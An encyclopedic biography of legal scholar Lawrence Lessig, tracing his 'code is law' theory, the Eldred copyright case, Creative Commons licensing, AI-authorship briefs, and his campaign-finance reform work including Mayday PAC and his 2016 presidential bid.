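# Lawrence Lessig: a career from internet law and Creative Commons to AI governance

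## Legal training and the theory that code regulates (1983 to 1999)

Lawrence Lessig (born 1961) is an American constitutional lawyer, a professor at Harvard Law School and a co-founder of Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes standard public copyright licences. He has spent most of his career on copyright and the financing of elections. Since 2023 he has also pressed for laws on the most capable AI systems, and in 2024 he began representing former employees of the AI company OpenAI without charge. He brought to that work a theory from the 1990s about how governments can influence behaviour by shaping the design of software.

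Lessig grew up as a conservative in Williamsport, Pennsylvania. He was active in the Teenage Republicans and expected to go into business. In 1983 he took degrees in economics and management at the University of Pennsylvania, then went to Trinity College, Cambridge, planning to stay a year. He stayed for three, studying philosophy and travelling in the Eastern Bloc, and came home a liberal in the American sense. In interviews he has credited Cambridge with changing his values and his career.

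Lessig then went to law school, spending his first year at Chicago before moving to Yale, where he graduated in 1989. Two prominent conservative judges hired him as a law clerk, a junior lawyer who researches cases and helps with opinions. He spent a year with Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, and the next with Justice Antonin Scalia at the Supreme Court. Both chose him for his ability, and he was the token liberal in both chambers.

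In 1991 Lessig joined the law faculty of the University of Chicago and became co-director of its centre for the study of constitutions in Eastern Europe. In *Code version 2.0* (2006), the revised edition of his best-known book, he recalled that the region was full of Americans telling former communists how to govern, some of them selling translated constitutions. He described the centre's own job as watching and gathering data, though he also helped Georgia draft a constitution. He saw that people wanted the state out of their lives. He then saw mafias take power, swindlers take pensioners' savings, and nobody replace the courts and schools.

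While teaching a course on the law of cyberspace at Yale in the spring of 1995, Lessig heard the same hopes from his students, this time about the internet. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, soon gave them a manifesto, a declaration of independence in which he told governments that they had no sovereignty online. This claim was stronger than the Eastern European one because it held that governments *could not* regulate the internet. Lessig rejected both claims because he believed that liberty depends on a certain kind of state, which somebody has to build.

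### The Microsoft case

Harvard hired Lessig in 1997, and he took a chair linked to the Berkman Center, the law school's institute for internet research. Harvard Magazine reported that on 11 December Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson made him special master, a court-appointed expert, in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft.

The dispute concerned a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. It barred Microsoft from requiring computer manufacturers to license another product as a condition of licensing its operating system, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". The government argued that Microsoft broke the decree by making manufacturers take its Internet Explorer browser with Windows 95. Microsoft answered that the browser and Windows 95 were one product. Jackson found the clause too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt, and asked Lessig to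 oversee evidence gathering and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

Microsoft complained that December that it had received no notice of the appointment and no chance to suggest or vet candidates. Then an e-mail surfaced in which Lessig had told a lawyer friend at Netscape, maker of the rival browser, about his trouble installing Internet Explorer: "Sold my soul and nothing happened." The line came from a Jill Sobule song, according to Time's *Under Bill Gates' Skin*, and Lessig meant it as a joke. The Harvard Crimson's *Lessig Will Remain Arbitrator of Microsoft* reported that Microsoft called him a "partisan of Netscape". Jackson dismissed the company's objections as "trivial" and "defamatory", but the appeals court stopped Lessig's work in February 1998, less than two months after it began. That June, the court ordered Jackson to revoke or revise the appointment in *United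 States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998). In the autumn, Lessig taught a Harvard seminar on the case with his colleague Jonathan Zittrain, according to the institute, now called the Berkman Klein Center.

### How code regulates

Lessig published his theory in 1999, at length in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and more briefly in an article, *The Law of the Horse*. He argued that people who thought the internet could not be regulated were treating its design as a fact of nature, when engineers had made that design and could change it. He calls the hardware and software that determine what people can do online "code", and their counterpart in the physical world "architecture".

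Lessig described four "modalities of regulation" that constrain a person at once: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Code is the architecture of cyberspace. Law threatens punishment by the state. Social norms also work by punishment, but a community imposes it rather than a central authority. Anyone who talked politics in a knitting newsgroup, for example, could expect abuse from the other members. Markets constrain through price. Architecture makes some actions difficult or impossible, as when a wall blocks a snoop's view or a password prompt keeps out someone without the password. Price and architecture constrain people at the moment they act, whereas legal and social penalties come afterwards, if at all.

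Legislators can therefore regulate behaviour directly or by changing one of the other three constraints. To reduce smoking, a government could ban it, tax cigarettes (market), pay for advertisements against smoking (norms) or make manufacturers cut the nicotine (architecture). The choice depends partly on cost, which Posner's field studies, but Lessig did not think cost was the only consideration. A life sentence would deter the theft of car radios, but so would a security code that makes a stolen radio useless in another car, and the code might well be cheaper and is certainly less barbaric. For parking offences, a life sentence might be the most efficient deterrent, since hardly anyone would risk it, but it would still be unjust.

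His main worked example is keeping pornography from children. In a shop, all four constraints help. The law forbids the sale, neighbours shun a shopkeeper who makes it, the magazine costs money, and the buyer is visibly a child. Lessig grants that a boy might try a false moustache or stilts, but disguises are expensive and do not work well. Online, in the 1990s, the last constraint disappeared, which weakened the others. Site owners could not tell children from adults, so they could not turn children away to obey the law or follow their own scruples, and price held back fewer children. Congress twice tried to regulate the suppliers directly. The Supreme Court struck down part of one statute in 1997, and a federal court blocked the other in early 1999.

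Lessig proposed changing the architecture instead. A statute would require browser makers to include a "kids-mode", with a password for leaving it. In that mode the browser would signal to every site that the user was a minor, and reveal nothing else about the user. A site that received the signal would have to block material legally "harmful to minors" and collect no identifying data. Two companies made 90 per cent of browsers, so the government would have little trouble enforcing the rule on them, and the FBI could run an automated program in kids-mode to find sites that let it in. Adults would not have to spend money or give up privacy to prove their age. The obvious gap is that the FBI would have had less power over the owners of foreign sites.

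Digital identity certificates for adults would also have distinguished them from children, but Lessig opposed this use. A certificate that carried its holder's age could carry name and citizenship too, and a government could then use it to control access to much else. He concluded that any law that works through code should reach no further than the purpose that justifies it.

Lessig was at least as worried that people would not recognize when code was regulating them. Drivers who resent a speed limit know which officials to vote against. But when AOL, the dominant online service of the time, limited chat rooms to 23 people, users were likely to assume the limit was technically necessary, though someone had chosen it and could have chosen 230. Governments can exploit the same confusion. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped doctors in federally funded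 family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. Patients would mistake the administration's policy for medical opinion. Lessig feared that regulation through software would give officials many more such chances to act without answering for it.

Companies can make rules this way without a legislature. Copyright law lets a reader quote or parody a book without permission, and the copyright eventually expires. Mark Stefik of the Xerox PARC laboratory had described "trusted systems", software that would let a publisher charge for each reading and prevent all copying forever. The programmer would not have to allow quotation. Lessig, who taught contract law, disagreed with people who likened such controls to contracts that users freely accept. He pointed out that a judge can refuse to enforce a contract on grounds of public policy, while a program carries out whatever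 its author wrote. He concluded that legislators have reason to restore public values where private code displaces them.

### The law of the horse

Lessig titled his 1999 article in reply to Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who had told a Chicago conference on cyberlaw that the subject did not exist. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Easterbrook recalled a dean who was proud that Chicago offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases deal with the sale, racing and treatment of horses, or with people kicked by them, but Easterbrook argued that a student who read them all would still understand the law poorly. He thought general courses in property, torts and commerce taught more, even to students who planned to trade horses.

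Easterbrook also thought that lawyers' predictions about technology were very likely to be wrong. The courts had not yet settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, so he thought they were not ready to design rules for computer networks. He advised making property rights clear and letting people bargain. Each file might carry its own terms for copying and payment, and programs could settle the transaction automatically.

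Lessig accepted the dean's test, which was whether a special subject could illuminate the whole of the law. He argued that cyberlaw passed it because the internet forces lawyers to notice that law competes with other regulators. They can then ask whether people can see who is regulating them, and whether a rule reaches further than its purpose requires, about a clinic or a road as well as a browser.

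Easterbrook's own remedy suggests that Lessig was right about this. A file that enforces its own copying terms is close to a trusted system. Easterbrook would rely on price to keep the terms reasonable, since sellers gain by offering terms that buyers will pay for. But the limits on copyright exist partly for later authors, who are not party to the sale. The warning about prediction was harder to answer, and Lessig mostly avoided it, writing of trusted systems that his aim was "not to predict". *Code* did contain predictions, and critics attacked them.

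### The second edition and the libertarian objection

By 2006, when the revised edition appeared, Lessig had moved to Stanford, and few people still believed that governments could not regulate the internet. He kept the book's structure and argument, reframed some of its examples and added links to later work. He used a new method for the revision, putting the first edition on a wiki, a site that readers can edit, with volunteer "chapter captains" in charge. At the end of 2005 he took the result as his draft. "I don't think I'll ever write a book that way again," he told ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, and when asked whether the book had improved, he said he didn't know.

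He also kept his forecast that digital identity technology would make the internet steadily easier to control. Friends had called the forecast a "whopper," but he wrote that he was more confident of it than he had been in 1999.

The first edition ended with a chapter called "What Declan Doesn't Get", aimed at Declan McCullagh, a libertarian journalist. The law professor David Post replied with a review, *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000). McCullagh responded in a tenth-anniversary debate published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2009). He agreed that software design matters but objected to letting politicians and judges, whom he called "technocratic philosopher kings", make the choices. He cited Congress's record: an anti-spam act that legalised junk e-mail, the Patriot Act, and a national identity-card law attached to an emergency spending bill for Iraq.

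Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, attacked Lessig's forecasts in *Code, Pessimism, and the Illusion of "Perfect Control"* (2009). He noted that AOL had opened its closed service to keep its customers, that copy protection had failed, and that anonymity was still normal online. He also argued that people can opt out of a product they dislike but not out of a law.

In *Continuing the Work of Code* (2009), Lessig denied wanting philosopher kings. *Code* had said that courts could not make these choices and that Americans had good reason to distrust their legislature. He still thought giving up on government would be catastrophic, arguing that a burst appendix is no less dangerous when no surgeon is available. He conceded that he had been wrong about digital certificates, which never became universal, but other tools now let companies locate users and follow them from site to site. A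 French court had relied on location technology in ordering Yahoo to filter its auctions. Lessig thought it mattered little that experts could evade such controls if most people never tried. Zittrain, another participant, gave the example of Thailand, which blocked YouTube over videos mocking its king. YouTube helped keep those videos from Thai viewers to get the block lifted, and Zittrain said that most people in such countries shrug and move on.

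Judging by the evidence available in 2009, Thierer was right about AOL and copy-protected music, and Lessig was right about tracking. Lessig also argued in his defence that the darkest predictions had failed because activists fought the technologies involved. That may be true, but it makes the predictions very hard to refute.

Thierer and Lessig were closer on principle than their tone suggests. Thierer held that markets usually fix bad code faster than governments do, and Lessig accepted this as a strong presumption but made an exception for spam. Lawsuits against spammers are slow and expensive, so network administrators had turned to private blacklists, which blocked a good deal of legitimate mail. In late 1998, one blacklist cut off e-mail from MIT to Hewlett-Packard because its operators disapproved of how MIT ran its mail servers. Lessig thought a better law against spam might have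 reduced the demand for such blacklists.

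## Copyright litigation and Creative Commons (1999 to 2008)

Lessig left Harvard for Stanford in 2000 and founded the law school's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). Its law clinic gave students real cases to work on. Kirby reported in *Rights Advocate Starts Stanford Tech Law Center* (2001) that the first six students were to handle subjects from online speech to Native Americans' rights to bandwidth. Jennifer Granick, who ran the clinic, had been a criminal defence lawyer for people accused of hacking.

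Lessig also wanted the centre to study whether cable companies should have to open their lines to rival internet providers. He thought they should, as telephone companies had to. In his second book, *The Future of Ideas* (2001), he argued that the internet had produced so much innovation because nobody needed the network owner's permission to try something new. He feared that cable companies and copyright holders were gaining the power to require permission.

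Two Swarthmore College students became clients of the clinic after posting leaked e-mails from Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines. The e-mails showed that the vote-counting system had no password, so someone could change the tally by telephone, according to Stanford Law School's *Defending Digital Free Speech*. Diebold sent internet providers dozens of letters claiming copyright infringement and demanding that they remove the e-mails. The clinic and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued, and Diebold withdrew its threats. In 2004 a federal court held that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights. It was the first company held liable under a ban on false takedown demands, according to EFF's *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling*.

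In 2006 Stanford CIS added a Fair Use Project, named after the copyright exception for uses such as quotation and parody. It represented Carol Shloss, a scholar whom James Joyce's estate had forbidden to quote Joyce or his daughter Lucia. She won the right to use the quotations she needed, and the estate paid $240,000 of her legal fees, as Falzone, the project's director, recounts in *Shloss v. Estate of Joyce*. The project also worked to make insurance cheaper for documentary makers by recruiting lawyers to defend them against certain copyright claims for free, which would lower the insurer's costs and therefore the premium. Film-makers with free counsel would also be less likely to cut a scene just because a rights owner threatened to sue.

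### Eldred v. Ashcroft

By the time the clinic opened, Lessig had been suing the government for two years. His client, Eric Eldred, was a retired programmer in New Hampshire who had put Nathaniel Hawthorne's work online in 1995, hoping to interest his daughters in it. They weren't interested, but Eldred went on to build a free online library of books whose copyright had expired. He planned to add Robert Frost's collection *New Hampshire*, which was due to come out of copyright in 1998.

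That year Congress passed the Copyright Term Extension Act, which added 20 years to existing and future copyrights. Most new works would now be protected for 70 years after the author's death instead of 50. For older published works such as Frost's, the term went from 75 years after publication to 95. Eldred could not add anything published after 1922 until 2019. He first announced that he would publish anyway, but that would have been a felony under another new law.

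The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" to promote progress. Lessig objected to extending copyrights that already existed. He accepted that life plus seventy years was a limited time and did not challenge that term for new works. But he argued that if Congress may postpone the expiry date whenever it comes near, a copyright need never end, and the word "limited" has no effect. The law professor Peter Jaszi called this perpetual copyright "on the installment plan". Lessig also claimed that the extension violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

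In *Free Culture* (2004), his third book, Lessig explained why he expected Congress to keep extending the term. He imagined Frost's estate earning $100,000 a year from three poems that were about to lose protection. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, another twenty years of royalties would have a present value of about $1,146,000. The estate would gain by spending anything up to that sum on campaign contributions if the money were sure to secure the extension, and it would face the same choice when the new term ran out. Disney's political action committee had given the maximum contribution to ten of the Act's thirteen original sponsors in the House.

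Lessig designed his case to persuade the Supreme Court's five conservatives, including Scalia, his former employer. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), they had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, which the government had defended as a regulation of interstate commerce. The government's reasoning would have allowed Congress to regulate anything. Lessig argued that a power to extend copyrights repeatedly would likewise have no limit. The trial court dismissed the case without a hearing, and an appeals panel ruled against him two to one. The dissenter, David Sentelle, one of that court's most conservative judges, accepted the argument from *Lopez*.

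Allies across the political spectrum filed amicus briefs, written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. Seventeen economists, including Milton Friedman, wrote that a longer term for existing works would not give anyone a reason to create more. Hal Roach Studios, which owned the Laurel and Hardy films, opposed the Act even though it profited from it. Most films of the period no longer earned anything, so nobody would pay to trace their owners and restore them, and the nitrate stock would dissolve before the copyrights expired. Books had a similar problem. Of the 10,047 published in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2000, and there was no list of who owned the rest.

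Lessig lost *Eldred v. Ashcroft* in the U.S. Supreme Court by seven votes to two on 15 January 2003. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that a "limited" term must be confined within bounds, but that those bounds can change. Congress had applied longer terms to existing works in 1831, 1909 and 1976 without creating perpetual copyrights, and she saw no important difference in the 1998 extension. She also found that Congress had a rational purpose, because the European Union had adopted a term of life plus seventy years and withheld it from works of countries that did not match it. She rejected the free speech argument because copyright protects an author's words but not the ideas, and fair use allows some copying of the words too. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the term was already so long that it was unlimited in practice.

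The majority did not mention *Lopez*. Lessig had thought the conservative justices would have to reconcile the two cases, and it had not occurred to him that they could ignore one.

Lessig blamed his own advocacy for the defeat in a magazine article, *How I Lost the Big One* (2004), and in *Free Culture*. Don Ayer, an experienced Supreme Court advocate on his team, had warned him that the justices would not upset an old practice unless they saw the harm it did. Lessig rejected the advice because he believed that the Court should decide on principle. At the hearing, Justice Anthony Kennedy said he saw no empirical evidence that long copyrights had impeded progress, and Lessig replied that he was not making an empirical claim. He came to regard this answer as his great mistake, since Kennedy had invited him to use such evidence and his allies had filed briefs full of it.

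Lessig is probably too hard on himself. Sandra Day O'Connor interrupted him within a minute to ask whether his argument would undo earlier extensions, and the ABA Journal noted that even Breyer worried about "horrendous" chaos if Lessig won. More evidence of harm would not have addressed that worry. Lessig also needed three more votes, and Kennedy was the only conservative whose question does much to support his theory.

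### Creative Commons

*Viral Spiral* (2008), David Bollier's history of the movement, describes Eldred telling Lessig in a Starbucks that he wanted to build a lasting alternative as well as overturn bad laws. Lessig promised him before the case began that they would create a commons of freely usable work whatever the courts did, and in *Inside the CC Founders Fireside Chat*, published by Creative Commons, he calls the organisation "the delivery on that promise". Lessig, Eldred and Hal Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, founded Creative Commons with several others in 2001. They worked out of Stanford Law School and released the first licences in December 2002.

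The licences deal with a side effect of automatic copyright. American authors once had to register a work or mark it with a notice to get full protection. Under the modern rules, which began with a 1976 statute, copyright covers a photograph or a blog post as soon as somebody makes it. This suits people who want to control their work, but people who would be glad to see theirs copied get the same "all rights reserved", and strangers have to find them and ask permission. Management consultants who looked at the plan for the licences wondered why anyone would give away rights they already had.

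A Creative Commons licence gives everyone permission in advance to use a work, on conditions that the copyright holder chooses from a short menu. The six main licences all require credit to the creator (attribution), but they differ in their rules on commercial use and adaptations. The holder can allow commercial use or prohibit it (non-commercial). The holder can also let people share adaptations, such as translations and remixes, freely, only on the same terms as the original (share-alike), or not at all (no derivatives).

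Each licence exists in three forms. Lawyers wrote the full legal text, which is the only version with legal force, according to Creative Commons' *Legal Code Defined*. A one-page "deed" summarises it in plain language. The third form is a machine-readable tag in a web page's code, which search engines can use to find works by licence. In *Code*, Lessig had worried about software that would enforce a publisher's terms automatically. The tag does not enforce the licence, and the licences forbid anyone who passes on a work from locking it with technical controls.

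Creative Commons' *Choosing a License* uses the example of a photographer called Jane. Suppose Jane has photographed a harbour and is happy for teachers and bloggers to use and crop the picture, but wants advertisers to pay. On the Creative Commons website she answers "no" to commercial use and "yes, if others share alike" to adaptations. The site gives her the Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike licence and a tag to paste into her web page.

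A teacher looking for reusable pictures of harbours can now find Jane's and check the deed. He may crop the photograph for a free worksheet without asking her, but he must credit her, keep her copyright notice, link to the licence and offer the cropped version on the same terms. A company that wants to sell the picture in a calendar has to ask Jane, who still owns the copyright and can charge what she likes. If the company prints it without her permission, she can sue, as she could before.

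Abelson recalled that the founders would have been amazed if a million people had used the licences. The latest official figure, in Creative Commons' *Celebrating 25 Years of Choosing to Share* (2026), is "tens of billions of works". Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* put the total at 1.4 billion for 2017, and the World Economic Forum (2025) still quoted 2.5 billion in October 2025. The latest figure is hard to compare with these because a different way of counting may account for much of the jump.

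### The books and the critics

Lessig made the case for this work to general readers in two books. *Free Culture* argues that creators have always built on earlier work, as Disney did with Grimm's fairy tales, and that long copyright terms and digital technology together now let owners demand permission for uses the law did not previously restrict. He released it under a Creative Commons licence. *Remix* (2008) is about people who make new work out of existing songs and films. Lessig had been lecturing on the subject for years, and *Creating the Creative Commons* (Bruns, 2005) reported a talk in which he described all culture as remixing that people had always done without permission. *Remix* argues that copyright law was turning a generation of children into criminals for doing the same with computers, and proposes exempting amateur remixes.

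Some of his sharpest critics came from the free-software movement. Its idea of copyleft, which requires people to pass on the same freedoms they received, had inspired share-alike. The movement's founder, Richard Stallman, holds that everyone should be free to change a program and sell copies. Advocates of similar freedoms for culture objected that the non-commercial and no-derivatives conditions take these away. Wikipedia generally does not accept pictures like Jane's, because it lets anyone reuse its pages commercially. Stallman also refused to endorse Creative Commons as a whole while it offered a few specialised licences that did not let everyone share exact copies, even non-commercially.

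Creative Commons withdrew two of those licences in 2007 but kept the non-commercial and no-derivatives conditions. Lessig thought that creators should choose, since musicians and film-makers may not need the same freedoms as programmers. That seems reasonable compared with "all rights reserved", which many of them would otherwise have kept. But the critics were right that the shared brand hides large differences between the licences.

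Rights holders thought Lessig was weakening copyright. In *Eldred*, the Nashville Songwriters Association called the public domain "legal piracy", and Dr. Seuss's representatives warned that people would use his characters to glorify drugs or make pornography. Lessig answered that the Constitution requires copyrights to end, and that Congress should not choose who may speak through a famous character. In 2010 ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, asked its members for money to fight Creative Commons and similar groups. Lessig replied that the licences depend on copyright and that authors use them voluntarily. This answers the charge of piracy, but songwriters have a better reason for caution, because the licences are irrevocable. Someone who releases a song under one cannot withdraw the permission if the song becomes a hit.

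### Copyright and AI

Lessig has since taken part in a dispute over whether a work made by AI can be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author, and two courts agreed. Lessig joined an amicus brief supporting Thaler in the appeals court and another in October 2025, when Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

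In the second, *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2025), Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues argued that denying copyright to AI-generated works would discourage investment and hurt small businesses and disabled artists who rely on AI. They pointed out that the Court had extended copyright to new technologies before, beginning with photography. They also proposed borrowing the work-made-for-hire rule, under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee creates. The government opposed Thaler's petition, and the Court declined it on 2 March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. The refusal set no national precedent but left the requirement of a human author in place.

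At the Creative Commons founders' event in June 2026, Lessig argued strongly against giving AI systems legal protections like those of people. His position is compatible with the brief's work-for-hire proposal, which would give the rights to a person or company, but it is harder to reconcile with the brief's argument that an AI system can itself be deemed an author. Fourteen people signed the brief, though, and Lessig may not have held every view in it.

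Lessig's essay *Zombie Copyright*, published on 19 October 2026, fifty years after the 1976 statute became law, calls the change to automatic copyright an "accidental disaster". In 1976 the change mainly affected businesses, because ordinary people seldom did anything that copyright law covered. Computers changed this by making copies at every step. Someone who e-mails a snapshot to a friend copies it to each machine along the way, and if the friend posts it on a blog, every visitor's computer makes another copy. Nobody in Congress had considered whether the law should reach that far. When Congress later turned to the internet, record companies and Hollywood had effective lobbyists, and the public had very few.

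The essay's subtitle describes copyright as meeting "yet another technology it does not grok". Lessig complains that a statute written for one world now governs a very different one, though no one accountable to voters decided that it should. The same complaint could be made about the Thaler brief, which asked judges to apply the 1976 statute to machines its drafters had never imagined.

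## Money in politics and the 2016 presidential campaign (2007 to the present)

In June 2007 Lessig announced that he would stop working mainly on copyright and spend the next ten years on what he called corruption. He had learned from *Eldred* that the courts would leave copyright terms to Congress. But Congress had passed the 1998 extension with almost no opposition, and it seemed unable to get even an easy question right. Lessig saw the same failure in climate policy. In both cases, he thought, the people who would lose from a sensible law were also funding election campaigns.

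Aaron Swartz, a programmer who had worked on the machine-readable form of the Creative Commons licences as a teenager, pushed Lessig to shift his focus from copyright and internet policy to political corruption. In a 2014 TED talk, Lessig recalled Swartz asking how he expected to make progress on copyright or the internet while the government was corrupt. When Lessig said it wasn't his field, Swartz asked whether he meant as an academic, and then what his answer was as a citizen.

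Early in 2008, supporters urged Lessig to run for a vacant House seat in California. He considered running but concluded that he would lose badly. Instead, he started Change Congress with Joe Trippi, who had managed Howard Dean's presidential campaign. Change Congress asked candidates to refuse money from lobbyists and political action committees and to support public funding of elections. It later became Fix Congress First and then Rootstrikers, a volunteer network named after Thoreau's remark that many people hack at the branches of evil while hardly anyone strikes at the root. The group's favourite bill, which would have matched small donations with public money, never reached a floor vote in either chamber.

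The Berkman Klein Center announced in December 2008 that Lessig was returning to Harvard as a law professor and director of the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics. He arrived the next summer and set up a five-year research programme on "institutional corruption", meaning legal influences that pull an institution away from its purpose. Medical research funded by drug companies was a typical subject. Aaron Swartz was a fellow at the Safra Center when he downloaded millions of journal articles through MIT's network. Federal prosecutors charged him over the downloads, and he killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial. Lessig took up the Roy L. Furman chair at the law school that year and called his inaugural lecture "Aaron's Laws".

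### Dependence corruption

In *Republic, Lost* (2011) Lessig applied this idea to Congress. *Federalist* 52, one of the essays written to win support for the Constitution, describes the House as a body that should be "dependent on the people alone". Lessig argued that members had come to depend on their funders as well, and that the funders are not the people. He called this dependence corruption, which can exist even if no member takes a bribe.

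Candidates depend on donors before anyone votes, because they cannot mount a serious campaign without raising money. In effect, there is a first election in which only donors take part. Members of Congress seeking re-election keep raising money throughout their terms, and Lessig cited estimates that this takes between 30 and 70 per cent of their time.

In a 2013 TED talk, Lessig invented a country named Lesterland to show how few people candidates call to raise money. It has 311 million inhabitants, of whom 144,000, or about 0.05 per cent, are called Lester, which is Lessig's own first name. The Lesters vote first, and a candidate must do extremely well with them to have a chance in the general election, where everybody votes. The public can reject any of the candidates, but the Lesters have already narrowed the choice. Lessig pointed out that about 0.05 per cent of Americans had given the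 maximum legal contribution to any federal candidate in 2010, and only 0.26 per cent had given $200 or more. By his count, 132 people supplied 60 per cent of the money spent in the 2012 campaign by super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

Members of Congress then learn to anticipate what donors will like. Leslie Byrne, a former Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, recalled a colleague advising her to "lean to the green", by which he meant money. Lessig expected the effect to be greatest on the hundreds of issues that only the affected industries follow. It may not appear on well-known issues, where voters are watching.

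Lessig also thought fundraising gave members of Congress a reason to keep laws complicated. He reported that when Al Gore's staff proposed deregulating part of the telecommunications industry, people in Congress asked how they would then raise money from it. Temporary tax breaks also help members raise money, because a company that benefits from one must lobby for its renewal each time it is about to expire. Lessig had imagined Robert Frost's heirs doing much the same with copyright.

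Lessig wanted more people to fund campaigns. Under his plan, each voter would get a $50 voucher, paid for by taxes, to give to candidates who agreed to take only vouchers and contributions of up to $100. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres had proposed a voucher scheme a decade earlier, and Seattle adopted one for city elections in 2015.

Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, reviewed the book in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2012 and argued that dependence corruption was really a complaint about inequality. The Lesters have more influence than other people, but they have done nothing corrupt in the ordinary sense. The label matters in court because *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the leading Supreme Court case on campaign finance, allows limits on contributions to prevent corruption but rejects limits on some people's speech meant to make others' relatively louder. Hasen himself favoured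 an equality argument and thought reformers should make it openly.

Lessig replied that he objected to whom Congress depends on and did not want to equalise speech. He argued that if members depended on a foreign king, the Framers would have called that corruption, however equally the king treated Americans. He and two researchers collected more than 300 uses of "corruption" from the founding period and found that only a handful referred to bribery, while many referred to institutions. He presented the results in an amicus brief in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), but the Supreme Court again limited corruption to the exchange of an official act for money (quid pro quo) or the appearance of such an exchange.

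The example of the foreign king shows that improper dependence can exist without inequality among citizens. In Lesterland, though, the two are very hard to separate, because the objection to depending on 144,000 citizens is that the other citizens should count as much. Lessig seems to have moved towards Hasen's view on this, since he called the main proposal of his presidential campaign the Citizen Equality Act.

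The evidence that Congress favours the rich is also less clear than Lessig's speeches suggested. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of such questions, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the rest. Both studies sorted people by income, a poor substitute for knowing who donated, and neither could include proposals that never reached the agenda.

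### Mayday PAC

In January 2014, on the anniversary of Swartz's death, Lessig began a 185-mile march across New Hampshire to make corruption an issue in the next presidential primary. That May he launched Mayday PAC, a super PAC meant to help abolish super PACs. The group planned to test the idea in a few congressional races in 2014 and, if it worked, raise far more in 2016 to elect a majority for reform.

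Small donors gave Mayday $1 million in less than two weeks and another $5 million by 4 July. Wealthier supporters, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, promised matching sums. Mayday spent more than $10 million on eight races, backing Democrats, Republicans and an independent.

Only two of Mayday's candidates won: Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Walter Jones, a North Carolina Republican. Both ran in seats their parties were very unlikely to lose. Mayday spent more than $2 million trying to defeat Fred Upton, a powerful Republican committee chairman from Michigan, who won by about 15 points. Mayday had set out to show that members of Congress who opposed reform could lose their seats for it, and it failed. The results do not show that voters were indifferent to corruption, since it was a good year for Republicans and most of Mayday's losing candidates were Democrats. In 2015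 Mayday turned to persuading sitting members to sponsor reform bills.

### The referendum president

*Republic, Lost* had sketched a more dramatic plan, in which a respected outsider would run for president on a promise to pass one reform and then resign. In June 2015 Lessig suggested Colin Powell, Bill Gates and several others as candidates. The broadcaster Cenk Uygur replied that Lessig should do it himself.

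On 11 August Lessig said he would seek the Democratic nomination if, by Labor Day, he had raised $1 million and none of the leading candidates had made reform their first priority. He reached the target on 6 September, the day before the deadline. The Citizen Equality Act would have registered voters automatically and made election day a holiday. It would have replaced single-member House districts with larger ones that elected several members by ranked voting, which makes gerrymandering much harder. It also included vouchers, matching funds for small donations, and limits on officials leaving to become lobbyists. Lessig planned to sign it as president and then hand over to his vice-president.

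Lessig hoped a candidate with a single promise would have a mandate Congress could not ignore. This was optimistic even by his own theory, because members would still have needed their donors at the next election. The promise to resign also polled badly. On 16 October he withdrew it on Bill Maher's television show and said he would serve a full term and take positions on everything else.

By then CNN had held the first Democratic debate without him. To qualify, candidates needed 1 per cent in three national polls taken during the previous six weeks, but most pollsters did not include Lessig. He blamed the Democratic National Committee, which had never formally welcomed him to the race as it had the other five candidates. Only one national poll included him in the two weeks after he entered, and he received 1 per cent in it. Several others asked about Joe Biden, who was not running. Lessig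 thought he was about to qualify for the second debate when, by his account, the party moved the polling period so that his third poll no longer counted. He dropped out on 2 November 2015. The campaign had raised $1,016,189 in total, slightly more than the amount it needed to start.

His complaint about the rules was reasonable, but a debate would not have solved the larger problem. He had hoped to turn the election into a referendum on the issue he thought came before all others, and few voters ranked it first.

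### Equal Citizens and the electors

Lessig carried on the campaign's programme through a nonprofit called Equal Citizens. Much of its early work was about how Americans choose presidents. Voters in each state formally pick electors, who then choose the president, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the most votes there. Equal Citizens helped challenge this winner-take-all rule in four states and lost in all of them.

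After Donald Trump won in 2016 with fewer votes nationwide than Hillary Clinton, Lessig wrote that electors were free to choose Clinton, and he arranged free legal advice for any who were considering breaking their pledges. Three Democratic electors in Washington state voted for Colin Powell, hoping that Republicans would join them behind a compromise candidate. The state fined them $1,000 each. Colorado replaced an elector who tried to vote for John Kasich. The disputes reached the Supreme Court, which considered whether states can enforce electors' pledges.

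Lessig argued the Washington case, *Chiafalo v. Washington*, by telephone in May 2020. He said that states could appoint electors but not control their votes, and that the Framers had expected electors to use their judgment. All nine justices ruled against him that July. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the power to appoint an elector includes the power to attach conditions, and that electors had nearly always voted as they promised. As in *Eldred*, the Court gave more weight to long practice than to Lessig's account of the original design.

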